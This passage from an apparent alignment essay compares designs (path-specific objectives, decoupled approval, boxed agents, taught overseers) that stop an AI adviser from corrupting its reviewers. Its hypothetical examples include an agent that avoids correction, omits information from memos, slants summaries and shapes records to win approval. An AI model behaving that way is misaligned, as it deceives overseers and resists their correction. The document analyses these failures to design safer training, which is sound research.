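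Such an agent may still want to protect its present standards from correction. Everitt and colleagues show this with their game of rocks and diamonds, in which the user corrects the agent's mistaken reward for rocks if the agent passes by. An agent that expects the correction to change its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its present standards would guide all its later actions has no reason to seek or avoid correction. It doesn't avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds. An adviser that plans like the first agent might omit from its memos anything that would lead the staff to revise their criteria.

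The protection also depends on assumptions that don't hold for people, including the assumption that standards affect only the score. This may be nearly true of standards written as code on a private computer. But staff who mind lateness also telephone the supplier when a lorry fails to arrive, so an adviser scored on punctuality could gain by making them angrier about delays, even though their anger no longer affects how anyone scores the month. Fixed criteria don't protect the record either, because a late delivery entered as "rescheduled" scores well whichever date's standards are used.

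Fixing the standards on day zero also prevents the panel from using what it later learns about what matters. If the supplier's invoices turn out to be full of mistakes, but the criteria don't cover invoices, the adviser's score won't reflect those mistakes.

Everitt and colleagues discuss a more flexible version, in which the agent uses the standards people would have developed if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the game, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts the correction that would result, and collects diamonds. The organisation could estimate something similar by watching how standards change in a comparable department without an adviser.

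The weakness of this version is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the harmless policy wouldn't have led to it. Suppose the staff catch the adviser slanting its summaries and add a rule against it. A harmless adviser would never have slanted its summaries, so the rule isn't part of the standards the agent is trying to meet.

### Leaving out reward that comes through the reviewer

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise these ideas. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good there and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. People's political beliefs and a panel's opinions are examples. The agent should get credit for what its action achieves, except for anything it achieves by changing the delicate part.

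To calculate this, the developers choose a default action, such as writing a neutral memo, and ask how the delicate part would have developed after it. They then score each possible action as if the delicate part had developed in that way:

score(a) = U(a, Z_default)

Here U is the total reward, and Z_default is the delicate part of the world as it would have been under the default action. Z_default doesn't depend on the agent's action a, so the agent has no control incentive on it.

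The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them and takes the short way. If the person's position counts as delicate and the default leaves them on the path, the short way has no value in the calculation, so the agent takes the long way. But if the person is already in the river for some other reason, the agent will take the short way. Similarly, an adviser trained like this wouldn't try to make the panel lenient, but could still take advantage of a panel that was already lenient.

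With the figures from the earlier payoff table, the method correctly ranks careful, honest work first for the contract. If the score uses the panel's response to an unshaped file, shaping the file no longer raises the chance of approval but still lowers the payoff by 0.05. The payoffs with a shaped file fall to 0.55 for a sound argument and 0.25 for a flawed one, below the 0.60 for careful, honest work.

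To get this result, the developers have to treat the adviser's summaries in the file as delicate, but not the carrier's receipts. If they treated the whole file as delicate, they would also leave out the recommendation's effect on the deliveries that the panel reads about, and lose the later information.

They also have to find out what the panel would have thought after a neutral month, even though the actual month wasn't neutral. Experiments alone can't measure such quantities, except for effects within a single time step, but a good enough simulation can. A practical substitute would be a second panel that has never dealt with the adviser and reads summaries written by someone else, which again separates the evaluators from the adviser.

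A system can still influence people without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where readers grow more interested in whatever they see. They treated readers' preferences as delicate but allowed the system an incentive to influence readers' loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, the new objective slowed the change in preferences without noticeably harming accuracy, but preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept showing readers the same topics.

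The method is therefore safe only where the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues say that this is hard to prove, and that several earlier proposals needed the same assumption without stating it. They count decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimisation as special cases of their method. A panel's standards may not be very stable. If the most useful memo on a late delivery calmly explains the reasons for it, a month of such memos may make the staff more tolerant of delays, even though the training didn't reward that.

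### Teaching the overseer

The developers can also show the panel's findings to the judge who will approve the next argument, without changing the adviser's score for the argument the panel reviewed. If the panel finds that a cost projection left out transport, the judge checks for transport from then on. The adviser's reward for each new argument still comes within the hour, before anyone knows how the contract will go.

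Cohen and colleagues describe a similar process for BoMAI. Suppose the operators discover a fault in a solution that had convinced them. They now understand the problem better, so they go back into the room and ask for a new proposal. In the next episode they ask for the best argument that this proposal will fail, and what they learn makes them better judges of the next proposal. Cohen and colleagues think this trial and error is acceptable because an agent with no goals outside the room can deceive its operators without causing a catastrophe. The contract adviser works outside any room, so its developers would need another reason to think the early mistakes will be harmless.

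Teaching can bring back the stake, depending on what the judge learns. Suppose the developers collect thousands of old arguments with the panel's verdicts and train a reward model to predict the verdict V from the argument a. With enough data, an accurate model gives each new argument the score

E[V | a]

Training maximises this same quantity when the argument's reward is the panel's verdict itself. The reward model removes the wait and the luck of the particular case, but an argument that tends to corrupt its own review still gets a high score because it does so. With the earlier figures and half of all arguments sound, the panel approves 50% of renewals when the file is honest and 90% when the adviser has shaped it. If an offer to keep the delivery log always leads to a shaped file, the reward model will learn to predict much higher approval for arguments that include the offer.

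A human judge can make the same mistake. In the discussion under his essay on rewards, Christiano conceded that an overseer will sometimes approve an action because "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past". He added that the risks can then appear "even in approval-directed agents with no hindsight".

Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale they didn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work reliably for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that such actions may be an important part of intelligent behaviour. Developers who rejected all of them would build a less capable system than their competitors.

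Dai pointed out that people who make their own decisions run the same risk. Someone defending a network might try many measures and keep each one if an imperfect detector then reports no attack, but a measure may have worked only by misleading the detector. Christiano had said earlier in the exchange that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they found them by luck or by a very powerful search, and that a powerful search is dangerous for the same reason. Training the adviser is such a search. A judge who misreads the record once may approve a few bad renewals, but an adviser trained on that judge's approval will learn to produce whatever the judge misreads.

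Lessons are safer for the judge to use when they come with a reason. For example, the judge can understand the rule "Check that the projection includes transport" and apply it to a new argument. "Arguments that offer to keep the log turn out well" is only a correlation, so the judge should look for an explanation before using it.

The developers can also choose which cases to teach from. They could pick some contracts at random, have an independent clerk keep the logs for those, and keep the adviser away from their panels. If 90% of renewals look good in the adviser's logs and 50% in the clerk's, about 20 contracts of each kind would give them an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could then teach the judge from the clerk's cases alone. This leaves fewer cases to teach from, but it takes much less work than taking these precautions for every contract.

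Under myopic training, an adviser gets no extra reward for slanting its argument to influence what a future judge learns. An outer loop that compares whole advisers over many months could still favour an adviser that does this. The judge also learns general lessons, so an argument that was right for unusual reasons may get no credit even after events confirm it.

### The designs compared

| Design | Later information it keeps | Causal link it cuts | Stake that remains |
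|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed record and reviewers | Longer study, and results from records the adviser can't write | From the adviser's work during the wait to the file and the panel | Anything the argument itself sets in motion |
| Boxed agent, with all rewards given before the door opens | Nothing from outside the room | From the outside world to the reward | Convincing the operator inside the room |
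| Decoupled approval | Facts that don't depend on which action the system took | From the action carried out to its own rating | Distortions that favour particular answers |
| Counterfactual ratings | Hindsight about the action taken, and guesses about the others | From the choice of an action to the identity of its rater | Hacking that the system already expects |
| Today's reward function | Later events, as far as the existing criteria cover them | From changed standards to the reward | False records, and opinions that affect events |
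| Path-specific objective | Results that reach the verdict without passing through the delicate part | From the reviewers' changed state to the reward | Parts of the world wrongly left out of the delicate part; harmful side effects also continue |
| Taught overseer | Lessons from earlier cases | From the verdict on an argument to the reward for that argument | Features that earlier verdicts favoured for bad reasons |
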